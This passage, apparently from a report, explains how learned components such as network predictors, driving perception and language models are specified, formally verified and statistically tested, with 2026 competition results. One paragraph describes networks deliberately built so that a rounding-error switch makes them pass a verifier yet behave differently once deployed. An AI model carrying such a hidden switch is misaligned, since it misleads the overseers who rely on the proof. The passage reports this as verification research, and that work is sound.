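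One of their tests was to predict the speed of a mobile connection from its last four measurements. Under the hand-written rules, steady trends continue, so 0, 2, 4, 6 should lead to 8. The researchers compared these rules with AutoSpec's and with those from a simple method that divides the inputs into an even grid. The coverage percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Cases covered | Covered cases where the rule was right | Combined score (F1) |
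|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 41% | 90% | 54% |
| Even grid | 99.6% | 78% | 87% |
| AutoSpec | over 99.9% | 72% | 84% |

AutoSpec scored much higher than the hand-written rules on the combined score, but the grid method did slightly better. On a network intrusion detection task with 78 inputs, AutoSpec scored 99.98%, while the grid method ran out of time and the experts could not write any rules. On a 5G radio task with 4,096 inputs, AutoSpec's score fell to 60%.

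In the connection-speed task, the true speeds broke AutoSpec's rules in 28% of the covered cases, so a network that predicted every speed perfectly would fail verification. The rules are more useful for finding predictions that deserve a closer look than for verification. When Jin and colleagues checked a small network against them, they found a case where the network predicted a sharp fall after the speed had been rising steadily.

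AutoSpec also attaches a statistical guarantee to each rule. With probability 1 − δ, the rule's true accuracy is no more than

ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2N))

below its accuracy on N examples. For 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, ε is about 0.55 percentage points. This sounds stronger than it is, because "accuracy" here counts every example outside the rule's input range as a success. A rule that applies to one example in a thousand and is always wrong would have an accuracy of 99.9%. That helps to explain how all of AutoSpec's rules for the 5G task could pass a test of their guarantees, even though they were wrong in more than half of the cases they covered. The formula also assumes that the rule was chosen before anyone looked at the examples, whereas AutoSpec uses the same examples to create the rule and to measure its accuracy.

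SpecTRA, a related tool, derives specifications from the older programs that networks replace. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, recorded the decisions of two established algorithms for choosing video quality and two for congestion control. Where both algorithms for a task avoid certain outputs, SpecTRA requires the network to avoid them too. For example, if a viewer has only 4 to 5 seconds of video in reserve and the last three downloads were slow, the network must choose one of the two lowest qualities. On test data, the video rules applied to 96% of one older algorithm's decisions and 59% of the other's, compared with 1% and 7% for earlier hand-written rules.

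Such rules are worth wanting because earlier research had found that Aurora, a learned congestion controller, sometimes kept cutting its sending rate to the minimum on an excellent connection. But developers adopt a neural network because it outperforms the older algorithms, and to do so it must sometimes behave differently. Even BBR, one of the two algorithms on which the rules were based, followed them in only 81% of the test cases where they applied. The researchers describe the rules as guidance rather than strict requirements, which seems right.

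### Describing the environment

A broad environment model like seL4's leads to useless alarms when applied to driving. Suppose two cars pass each other on a country road at 70 km/h, a metre and a half apart. If the other driver can steer freely in the model, a verifier will find a run in which that driver swerves too late for any braking system to prevent the crash. Every design fails, so the result does not help an engineer choose between them. The engineer can assume that drivers stay in their lanes, but then the proof does not cover a drunk driver who swerves.

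Probabilistic programs, which make random choices, offer a middle way. Each run can produce a different traffic scene. Such a program might place a pedestrian between 10 and 100 metres ahead, pick a walking speed, and make it rain in one scene out of ten. Seshia's group helped to develop Scenic, a language for writing these programs. The model can keep the swerving driver as a rare event, and the property becomes a statement such as "the car keeps its distance in at least 99.99% of scenes". Where nobody knows a probability, the model can leave the choice open and the verifier can assume the worst case. Seshia and colleagues also recommend including uncertainty about the probabilities in the model. If data suggest that between 0.5% and 3% of pedestrians at the kerb step out, the verifier should check the whole range.

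These models still leave out whatever their authors did not think of, and simulators add further errors. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of an international workshop, describes a robot arm for removing space debris, for which engineers had written 20 requirements. Some appeared satisfactory in simulation, but tests on a physical robot revealed the limits of the hardware.

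Engineers can ask what the system needs from its environment instead of describing the whole environment. In this approach, which Seshia and colleagues call introspective environment modelling, designers derive assumptions that are sufficient for safety, and the system checks them while it runs. Ideally the assumptions are as weak as possible, so that they hold in the most situations. They must also be easy to monitor and to explain to a driver, and these aims can conflict.

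For example, if the network reliably recognises pedestrians at 38 metres, then by the braking formula a car at 70 km/h is safe only if the road allows it to slow by 8 metres per second every second. The car can estimate the available braking from wheel slip. If the estimate drops to 5 metres per second every second, the assumption of 8 is false, but slowing to 57 km/h makes 38 metres sufficient again.

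For more complicated systems, programs can find the assumptions. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) presents a method that tries to learn a short temporal logic formula for the inputs that lead to acceptable outputs. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) describes a method that can also find arithmetic relations between several inputs. On an industrial model, its results were close enough to the engineers' own assumptions to be of practical value. The method has to balance excluding unsafe inputs with admitting as many safe ones as possible.

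The same idea works for the boundary between a network and the rest of the system. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyzes the system without its perception network. It confirms that the system would be safe if perception were perfect, then computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that keeps the system safe. Proving that the network satisfies this assumption is infeasible, so a monitor checks the outputs during operation. Developers can also use the assumption to train and test the network.

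In the braking example, a car can monitor its speed and estimated grip, but it cannot use the same camera and network to check the important assumption that the network has recognised everyone in the road. It needs another source of information, such as SMIRK's radar, but the radar cannot tell a person from a box.

### An open-ended assistant

A language-model assistant has no single task, so it is hard to say what a specification for it would look like. The approach that worked for the car, starting from the whole system, needs a precise requirement at that level, such as "the car stays 5 metres away". There is no obvious way to state "the assistant is helpful and does no harm" as precisely.

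*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proposes specifying one behaviour at a time, as a probability. A typical specification requires the model to respond safely to at least 99% of the prompts from a stated distribution. The developer writes this distribution as a probabilistic program. For example, to test the model over a long conversation, the program can pick a random path through a graph that links similar harmful questions, and ask the questions along the path in order. Repeating this many times gives a range that contains the true probability with, say, 95% confidence.

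Several groups had already certified particular behaviours in this way, including equal treatment of different groups of people, reading comprehension, and whether an AI agent selects the right tool. Each behaviour needed custom code, and Lumos is meant to express them all in one language. With it, Chaudhary and colleagues found that the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave incorrect and unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain. They also found, with 95% confidence, that the small language model Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information. For this result they used a separate tool that bounds the probability of a leak for each prompt across all the replies the model might produce, not just one sample.

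The 24% applies to prompts designed to extract the information. The figure might be close to zero for everyday prompts, so anyone reading such a certificate needs to know which prompts it covers. Unlike a training set, however, these programs are short enough for people to read and dispute.

The other essential part is a test of whether a reply is acceptable. A simple program can check whether a reply contains a particular email address, but not whether medical advice is sensible. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents in ordinary language about how their assistants should behave. These are specifications in the everyday sense, and they cover far more than any formal property does. But, as with the rules for AI agents, another language model usually judges whether a reply complies. Its weights, which nobody can read, then become part of the specification.

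Sometimes a user's request is precise enough to specify the result. A program that sorts a list, for example, has an exact specification, and AI can increasingly write such specifications. The models in *AuXSpec* (2026) turn descriptions of programming problems into formal statements of what the answer must satisfy, and *Specula* (2026) describes AI agents that write specifications for existing system software. These specifications make it possible to check the assistant's work without specifying the assistant itself. This approach does not help a user who asks for advice on a difficult letter to a landlord, because nobody can write down in advance what a correct answer would be.

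## What can be proved about a neural network?

Where a network has a written specification, such as the error bound for a learned index, the question of whether it satisfies that specification is purely mathematical. Given a trained network N, a set of inputs X and a set of safe outputs S, the verifier has to show that

N(x) ∈ S for every x in X

With its weights fixed, the network N is an ordinary function. A verifier that checks whether N has a given property can return a proof, an input that violates the property, or "unknown" if it runs out of time or its method is too coarse. The verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a violating input.

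### Bounds and cases

The networks that people verify mostly use the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Here is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two such units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

Suppose the specification is y ≤ 1.5. The simplest method, interval propagation, computes a range for each value in the network, one step at a time. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification. For y to reach 2, x1 − x2 would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but the intervals don't capture how h1 and h2 are related.

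Splitting into cases restores the connection between h1 and h2. If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 is 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 < x2, then h1 is 0 and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the specification holds.

A verifier can also use linear bound propagation, which keeps bounds as formulas in the inputs instead of plain numbers. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most the straight line (z + 1)/2, so h1 is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 is at most (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. The inputs cancel when these bounds are added, which gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. The method still overestimates, because at z = 0 the line gives 1/2 while ReLU gives 0, and such errors build up from layer to layer. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this family "can make stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations",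 but that they work well in practice.

The leading tools combine bounds and cases in a procedure called branch and bound. A tool first computes bounds for the whole input set. If they are too loose, it picks a unit whose input might be positive or negative and computes tighter bounds for each case separately. It keeps splitting cases this way until it has proved them all or found a counterexample. With n units whose sign is undecided, there can be up to 2<sup>n</sup> cases, which for 50 units is more than 10<sup>15</sup>.

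No method is likely to be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was always fast could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks.

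*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set that shows where the difficulty comes from. Each of its 100 networks encodes a logic puzzle, in which a solver must choose on or off for each of up to 100 switches to satisfy a list of conditions. Each switch is an input, and a counterexample to the specification is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that could handle all such networks quickly could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly. Yet four tools solved all 100 instances, even though trying the settings of 100 switches one by one would be infeasible. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so finding out how well tools handle the networks that people want to verify requires measurement.

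### The 2026 competition

The competition has provided such measurements every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, with 25 benchmarks. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and there were 30 benchmarks. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bound propagation with branch and bound, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

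Many of the image benchmarks test local robustness. The input set is every image that differs from a given one by at most ε in each pixel value, and the property is that the network gives them all the same label. The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
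| Networks in system software | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The 94% depends on the choice of instances. The tiny sentence classifiers account for almost a third of the total, but the winner's share would still be 91% without them. Some proposers removed the easy cases beforehand, so the figure is lower than it would be for randomly chosen images. On the other hand, a benchmark entered the main track only if at least half of the participants voted for it.

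Verification of small networks has improved greatly. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks, each with 300 units and five inputs, that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. When Katz and colleagues first tried to verify properties of these networks in 2017, some checks took days and others did not finish. In 2026 the winner solved all 186 instances, each within a time limit of under two minutes. It also solved every instance about system software, including error bounds for learned indexes and monotonicity for networks that estimate how many records a query will return. However, the proposers had to simplify these networks. A learned index normally has several small networks, with one choosing which to consult next. Verifiers could not conveniently handle this choice, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace them.

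The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16, the largest network in the competition, has 138 million, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allowed changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values. Yet the winner failed on 77 of the 200 instances for vision transformers about two thousand times smaller. Difficulty depends more on the size of the input set, the number of units it leaves undecided and the operations the network uses.

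The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, although it ranked only tenth overall. The benchmark's proposers had filtered out almost every instance with a known counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers as a result. A tool that always answered "holds" would have got the same score on this benchmark. ACT may be right, but it gave wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its 200 claims need an independent check.

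Verifiers have bugs too, and they are part of the trusted computing base of any proof they produce. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 incorrect results in the main track. Even the winner had one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but at present, accepting a claim that none exists usually means trusting the verifier. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a certificate with each proof.

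### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, and they are far larger than any network in the competition. The Qwen model that gave 80 different answers about Richard Feynman has 235 billion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as VGG16 and three million times as many as the vision transformers. Memory is one obstacle to verifying them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard tools must hold the weights and the coefficients of the bounds on a single graphics processor, and they adapt methods used to train large models to divide the work among several.

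More memory does not make the bounds tighter. A ReLU unit has two linear cases, but an attention layer multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, then applies exponentials and a division, so it cannot be split into cases as simply. Bollig (2026) observes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that few works so far deal with verifying transformers.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) handles larger networks than the competition but proves much less about each one. It takes a finding about how an attention layer behaves on one input and tries to certify that the finding holds for all nearby inputs. In the first layer of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, its method certified 85.4% of 480 queries at the small perturbation size of 0.005, compared with 8.5% for interval propagation and 0.2% for standard linear bound propagation. However, the same comparison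 lists only 44.8% of the queries as stable under a search for counterexamples. A valid certificate rules out any counterexample, so the two percentages cannot describe the same property, and the 85.4% is hard to interpret. The certificates also concern only the inside of one layer and do not guarantee anything about the text that GPT-2 writes.

Theory suggests that the difficulty is fundamental, at least when prompts can have any length. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer in which each position attends to exactly one other. It proves that deciding whether the transformer accepts any text at all, which is about the simplest question a verifier could face, is EXPSPACE-complete. This puts the question in a class believed to be much harder than NP. A small transformer can count up to 2 to the power 2<sup>N</sup>, where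 N grows with the transformer's size, so the shortest text it accepts may be extremely long. For N = 10, the count already has more than 300 digits. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proves that without any limit on numerical precision, the question is undecidable for common theoretical models of transformers, which means that no algorithm can answer it in every case.

These theorems do not rule out proofs about a particular language model, which has limited precision and a maximum prompt length. In principle a verifier could try every prompt. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10<sup>5000</sup> prompts of 1,000 tokens, so any practical proof would have to exploit some regularity in the trained weights. It would also need a formally stated property worth proving, and hardly any exist for an open-ended assistant.

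### Proofs about numbers that computers do not have

The proof that y ≤ 1 used exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds at every step. For most trained networks the resulting errors are tiny and matter only if the output comes very close to the limit. Someone who builds a network to deceive a verifier can make these errors matter much more.

Because of rounding, a unit that adds 0.1, 10<sup>20</sup> and −10<sup>20</sup> in that order gives 0 instead of 0.1. A later unit can multiply the sum by 10 to make a switch that is 1 in the verifier's exact arithmetic but 0 on the customer's machine. The rest of the network can be designed to behave well only when the switch is 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic in a similar way. These networks misled every verifier tested. *Exploiting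 Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted the claims of two verifiers.

Some verifiers keep track of their own rounding errors, so their results about the exact function can be trusted. But the deployed network computes a slightly different function. Szász and colleagues argue that verifying the deployed network, whose order of operations may vary at random, is computationally much harder. Software such as Vosti, which fixes the order of operations whatever else the server is doing, would at least give the verifier a single computation to analyse.

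The competition's organisers met the same problem when they had to judge disputes between tools. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it broke the specification to within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026 a counterexample's input must meet the specification's conditions on inputs exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the specification is y ≤ 1.5 and this run gives 1.51, the counterexample is accepted, and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points, as many as 15 correct answers earn. If the run gives 1.49995, the tool that submitted the input still gets full points, because the result is within 0.0001 of the limit, but no other tool loses any. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since other software might give 1.50001 for the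 same input.

### Training a network so that the proof succeeds

Verifiers can prove more about a network if its developers train it to be easier to verify. In certified training, the developers compute bounds on the network's output over a neighbourhood of each training image, then minimise the loss for the worst output within those bounds. Training then favours weights for which simple bounds are tight.

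The competition included six networks trained in this way. Before the competition, Konstantin Kaulen had run α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the tool proves local robustness. The figures for the CIFAR-10 networks, which sort small colour photographs into ten classes, were as follows.

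| Largest change per pixel value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Training a network to be provably robust makes it much less accurate. An ordinarily trained network classifies well over 90% of these photographs correctly, but one trained to withstand changes of 8/255, which are hard for a person to notice, misclassifies more than two in five even when the photographs are unaltered.

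The timeouts also make it unclear which network is more robust. At 2/255, the share of images that are correct and robust is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one, because an image that timed out may or may not be robust. The wide network's certified accuracy may be lower only because of the verifier's limits. For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 instances from the six networks, including 36 that had timed out or taken at least 100 seconds, and the winner solved 38 of the 60.

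### A congestion controller with certificates

*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) applied certified training to system software. It started from Orca, a learned congestion controller built on TCP Cubic, a widely used hand-written one. Cubic sets the congestion window, the amount of data a sender may have in transit at once. At regular intervals, a neural network with two layers of 256 units multiplies this window by 2<sup>2a</sup>, where a is the network's output, between −1 and 1. The network can therefore set the window to anything between a quarter and four times Cubic's value.

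Orca performs well on average but poorly at times. In one test, Cubic computed a window of more than 100 on a link with spare capacity, and the neural network repeatedly reduced it to below 50. In another, Yang and colleagues added random errors of up to 5% to the measured delay, and Orca left much of the link's capacity unused in conditions where it had previously performed well.

They wrote down two properties. The performance property has two clauses, which use a scale from 0 to 1 for the time that data wait in queues:

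- If the recent delays have all been at least 0.75, the window must not grow.
- If they have all been at most 0.25, the window must not shrink.

The robustness property requires that an error of up to 5% in the measured delay change the window by no more than 1%.

During training, a verifier checks the current network at every step by interval propagation. It replaces the delay with a range, leaves the other measurements at their observed values and computes a range for the change in the window. It then returns the fraction of that output range that the property allows, because a yes-or-no answer would nearly always be no early in training and would teach the network little. For example, if delays are high and the change in the window could be anywhere from −8 to +2, the property allows eight tenths of the range and the score is 0.8. To tighten the bounds, the verifier divides the delay range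 into five pieces and treats each separately. The training reward is three quarters Orca's original reward and one quarter the verifier's score.

Yang and colleagues trained one controller for each property and tested both on 22 recorded or artificial patterns of link capacity. For these tests they divided the delay range into 50 pieces and counted how many the verifier could certify.

| Share of pieces certified | Orca | C3 |
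|---|---|---|
| High delay, window must not grow | 24–44% | 54–69% |
| Low delay, window must not shrink | 14–43% | 67–75% |

All 50 pieces passed in 50–66% of time steps for high delays and 62–71% for low delays. For the robustness property, the figure was 44–70%, compared with less than 5% for Orca.

C3 also performed better in use, with some exceptions. Delays are compared at the 95th percentile, the level that only 5% of measurements exceed. C3's delays were 7–38% lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29–78% lower on links with large ones, but it used 7.5% less bandwidth than Orca on links with large buffers and rapidly changing capacity. It had 13–84% lower delays than Cubic and used 2–7% more bandwidth than Vegas, an older algorithm that reacts to delay. Compared with BBR, the hand-designed controller that clearly beat Sage, C3 had 12–37% lower delays but used 2–8% less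 bandwidth. Under noisy measurements, Orca's use of the link fell by up to 18%, and that of the controller trained for robustness fell by at most 2%. Training ran at about a fifth of Orca's speed.

These gains are useful, but the paper overstates them when it describes C3 as a controller that comes with a certificate. In a third to a half of the time steps, the performance property had no complete certificate, though it may still have held in some of them, since intervals overestimate. Each certificate also covers only a range of delays around a state that the controller reached, with the other measurements fixed, so it does not extend to network conditions outside the tests. It also covers only one decision, and proving that a queue stays short over many decisions would require a model of the network, which C3 does not have.

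The property is also weak, because a controller that never changed its window would satisfy both clauses. Its value lies in guiding training. When Yang and colleagues trained Orca in the usual way, its reward rose while its verifier score fell, so training on the reward alone was making it break the rules more often. Part of the improvement probably comes simply from training the network to respond to delay, as Vegas does. But the quality of the bounds also mattered, since the 95th-percentile delay was 1.88 times as high with one piece instead of five. The later version of the work, *Canopy*, describes the method more modestly, as "quantitative certification" that guides training and helps to evaluate the result.

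### What a robustness proof covers

Local robustness became the standard property largely because people can state it precisely. As Bollig notes, they can hardly do the same for "this picture shows a dog". But a classifier that labelled every picture a dog would be perfectly robust. Certified accuracy excludes such a classifier by also requiring the correct label, but that label comes from the test data and may be wrong.

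The proofs also apply only to neighbourhoods of particular images. Changing the pixel values of one CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 2/255 gives about 10<sup>2147</sup> different images, far more than any test could cover, but they all look like the same photograph. A second picture of the same subject, taken a moment later, differs by much more than 2/255 in many pixels, so it lies outside the neighbourhood.

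Another benchmark in the competition, MetaRoom, shows how small the neighbourhoods can be in physical terms. The task is to prove that a robot gives an indoor object the same label when its camera moves. The winner did so for 93 of 100 instances, with movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 70 km/h covers that distance in half a microsecond, so it would take millions of successive proofs to cover the 20 images in which the braking system has to recognise a pedestrian.

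Developers can choose more meaningful input sets, but then the proof depends on how they translate meaning into numbers. The sentence classifiers in the competition have safety tasks, such as recognising when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. For each sentence, the proposers generated rephrasings, used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained the results. In 662 of 1,080 boxes, tools found a point that the classifier gets wrong, but nobody knows whether any real sentence corresponds to those points. The other 418 boxes have proofs, but a user's new rephrasing may fall outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, which is much larger than the classifier.

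Proofs about a network's behaviour are most informative when it has few inputs and each has a clear meaning, because a set of inputs can then cover every situation of a certain kind. For example, a proof that a collision-avoidance network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is near and approaching head-on would hold for all speeds and angles in the stated ranges, including those nobody tested. But the proof covers only a single piece of advice, and whether the aircraft stays safe depends on what happens next in the control loop.

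Verifiers can also provide evidence about behaviour that nobody has specified. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) start from the idea that networks which learned a task properly will agree with one another, while those that failed will fail in different ways. They trained 16 networks to balance a pole on a moving cart, on a track extending 2.4 units to either side. They then used a verifier to find the largest disagreement between each pair anywhere on a track extending 10 units, and repeatedly discarded the networks that disagreed most, leaving three. Only five of the original 16 did well in tests on the longer track, including all three that remained.

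The method also helped select better versions of Aurora, the learned congestion controller that sometimes cut its sending rate to the minimum on an excellent connection. The verifier proves a bound on how much the networks disagree across every input in the stated range. That agreement indicates correctness is a hypothesis, which Amir and colleagues support with experiments. It would fail if all the networks had learned the same mistake from the same data.

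## How much can testing show?

Few AI components come with a proof of anything their users care about, so most of the evidence about them comes from running them on examples and counting the mistakes. This works well for moderate error rates. Suppose a team tests a pedestrian detector on 10,000 images picked at random from those it will process in use, and it gets 93% of them right. The team can then be 95% confident that the true accuracy is within about half a percentage point of 93%. The calculation doesn't depend on the network's size or require anyone to understand how it works. Testing becomes difficult when the acceptable failure rate is very low or when the tests differ from use.

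### Very low failure rates

If a component fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−np</sup>. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. A team that sees no failures in n trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that

p ≤ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a component fails at most once in 1,000 trials, a team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one trial fails, the team needs about 4,700 trials in total.

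Airliners must meet a far stricter standard. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put that life at 10<sup>8</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup> flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a limit of about 10<sup>−9</sup> failures per hour. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

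Bloomfield and Rushby use a different rule. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about 50–50. One way to derive this is to treat every failure rate as equally plausible beforehand. The chance of surviving another m hours is then n/(n + m), which is one half when m = n. This rule leads them to 10<sup>9</sup> hours of testing, or around 115,000 years, and even 1,000 copies running side by side would need more than a century. Their figure is a third of the other one because it gives less assurance, only an even chance of another 10<sup>9</sup> hours without failure.

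### Why airliners pass

Regulators do certify airliners, and the safety record supports their judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how with a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with what engineers already know about the design. Let c be their confidence, before any testing, that the system contains no dangerous faults. If it contains none, it will never fail dangerously. If it does contain some, nobody knows the failure rate λ, so the method assumes whichever rate makes the prediction worst. After n hours without a failure, the chance of another m hours without one is at least the smallest value, over all λ, of

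[c + (1 − c)e<sup>−λ(n+m)</sup>] / [c + (1 − c)e<sup>−λn</sup>]

This gives the last two rows of the table. The first row follows from the 50–50 rule.

| Confidence before testing that there are no faults | Chance of another n hours without failure | Chance of another 10n hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | at least 83% | at least 60% |
| 95% | at least 98.7% | at least 96.4% |

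Bloomfield and Rushby assume a 95% chance that the system has no faults and conclude that after n hours of testing without a failure, another 10n failure-free hours are likely. Most of that assurance exists before testing, since a system with a 95% chance of having no faults has at least a 95% chance of never failing. The tests mainly protect against the possibility that the engineers were wrong and the system has faults that often cause failures.

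The tenfold gain makes testing feasible when combined with a second idea, bootstrapping. A new airliner does not need 10<sup>9</sup> safe hours at once. Only a few aircraft fly in the first year, for perhaps 10<sup>5</sup> hours in total, so 10<sup>4</sup> hours of testing are enough. That takes about 14 months on one test rig, or six weeks on ten. The first year's flying then provides evidence for more flying in the second year, and so on.

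The 95% is only an illustration, and a one in twenty chance of a fatal flaw in a new airliner would alarm anyone. Real confidence has to be higher, and it comes from understanding the design. Engineers list the hazards, derive requirements that deal with them, show that the software meets the requirements, and show that any code not derived from a requirement is harmless. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that learned components can qualify, because training produces behaviour without producing reasons that an engineer could state and check. (They would rather surround such a component with simpler guards.)

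Many AI components are already known to have faults, so c is zero and the formula guarantees nothing, however long the tests run. A vision network known to miss 7% of pedestrians is one example. The exceptions are components with a property that someone has established for every input, such as a learned index whose error a developer has measured on every stored key. For these, c can be high for the same reason as in conventional software. A company that gradually expands its use of an AI component without such evidence has only the 50–50 rule to rely on, so each time it doubles its total experience, it has even odds of seeing a failure.

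### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the corresponding calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not establish safety before the cars went into use.

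Companies put driverless cars into use anyway, and their fleets have since driven much further than a test programme could. Waymo's researchers compared the company's first 56.7 million miles without a human driver with human driving in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because there were so few such crashes. By September 2025 the total had reached 127 million miles, and the reduction was about 90%.

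This is strong evidence about injuries on the roads where Waymo operates, although the company compiled it. It is much weaker evidence about deaths. Even if nobody had died in 127 million miles, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate in RAND's calculation. The miles also come from many versions of the software, so adding them together assumes that no update has made the cars less safe. The total is not evidence about other companies' cars.

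Matching human drivers may not be enough either. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, when he was head of Volkswagen, as saying that even 320 deaths a year in Germany from driverless cars would be a disaster, although that is a tenth of the present toll. They put the target at 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Showing the first of these by driving alone would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. (They also convert one death per billion miles at 25 mph into 4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour, which should be 2.5 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. Their conclusion survives the correction, since 100 times safer than human drivers is about 2.5 × 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour, close to the limit for airliners.)

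### Inputs that the tests left out

All these calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of use. Suppose a vision network fails on 1 in 10,000 images of the kinds in its test set, but on 5% of images with snow, which the test set left out. If 1% of the images in use contain snow, the overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0006

This is six times the tested rate, and five out of six failures happen in snow. In a week when one image in ten is snowy, the failure rate is about 50 times the tested rate.

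A larger test of the same kind does not help, because another million images without snow would only make the 1 in 10,000 figure more precise. A random sample of 30,000 images from actual use would include about 300 with snow, and the component would fail on about 15 of those, enough for developers to notice. But developers need the evidence before the component goes into use, and next winter's images do not exist yet. The problem is worse when an attacker chooses the inputs, because all of them can then be unfamiliar.

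### Conformal prediction

Some guarantees do not require anyone to describe the distribution of inputs. The best known is conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). Instead of a single answer, it returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a network that classifies road signs, the simplest version works like this:

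1. Set aside 99 labelled images that played no part in training.
2. For each one, calculate 1 minus the score that the network gave to the true label. If a stop sign got 0.88 for "stop", the result is 0.12.
3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.94.
4. For a new image, do the same calculation for every possible label, and return all the labels with a result no greater than the cut-off.

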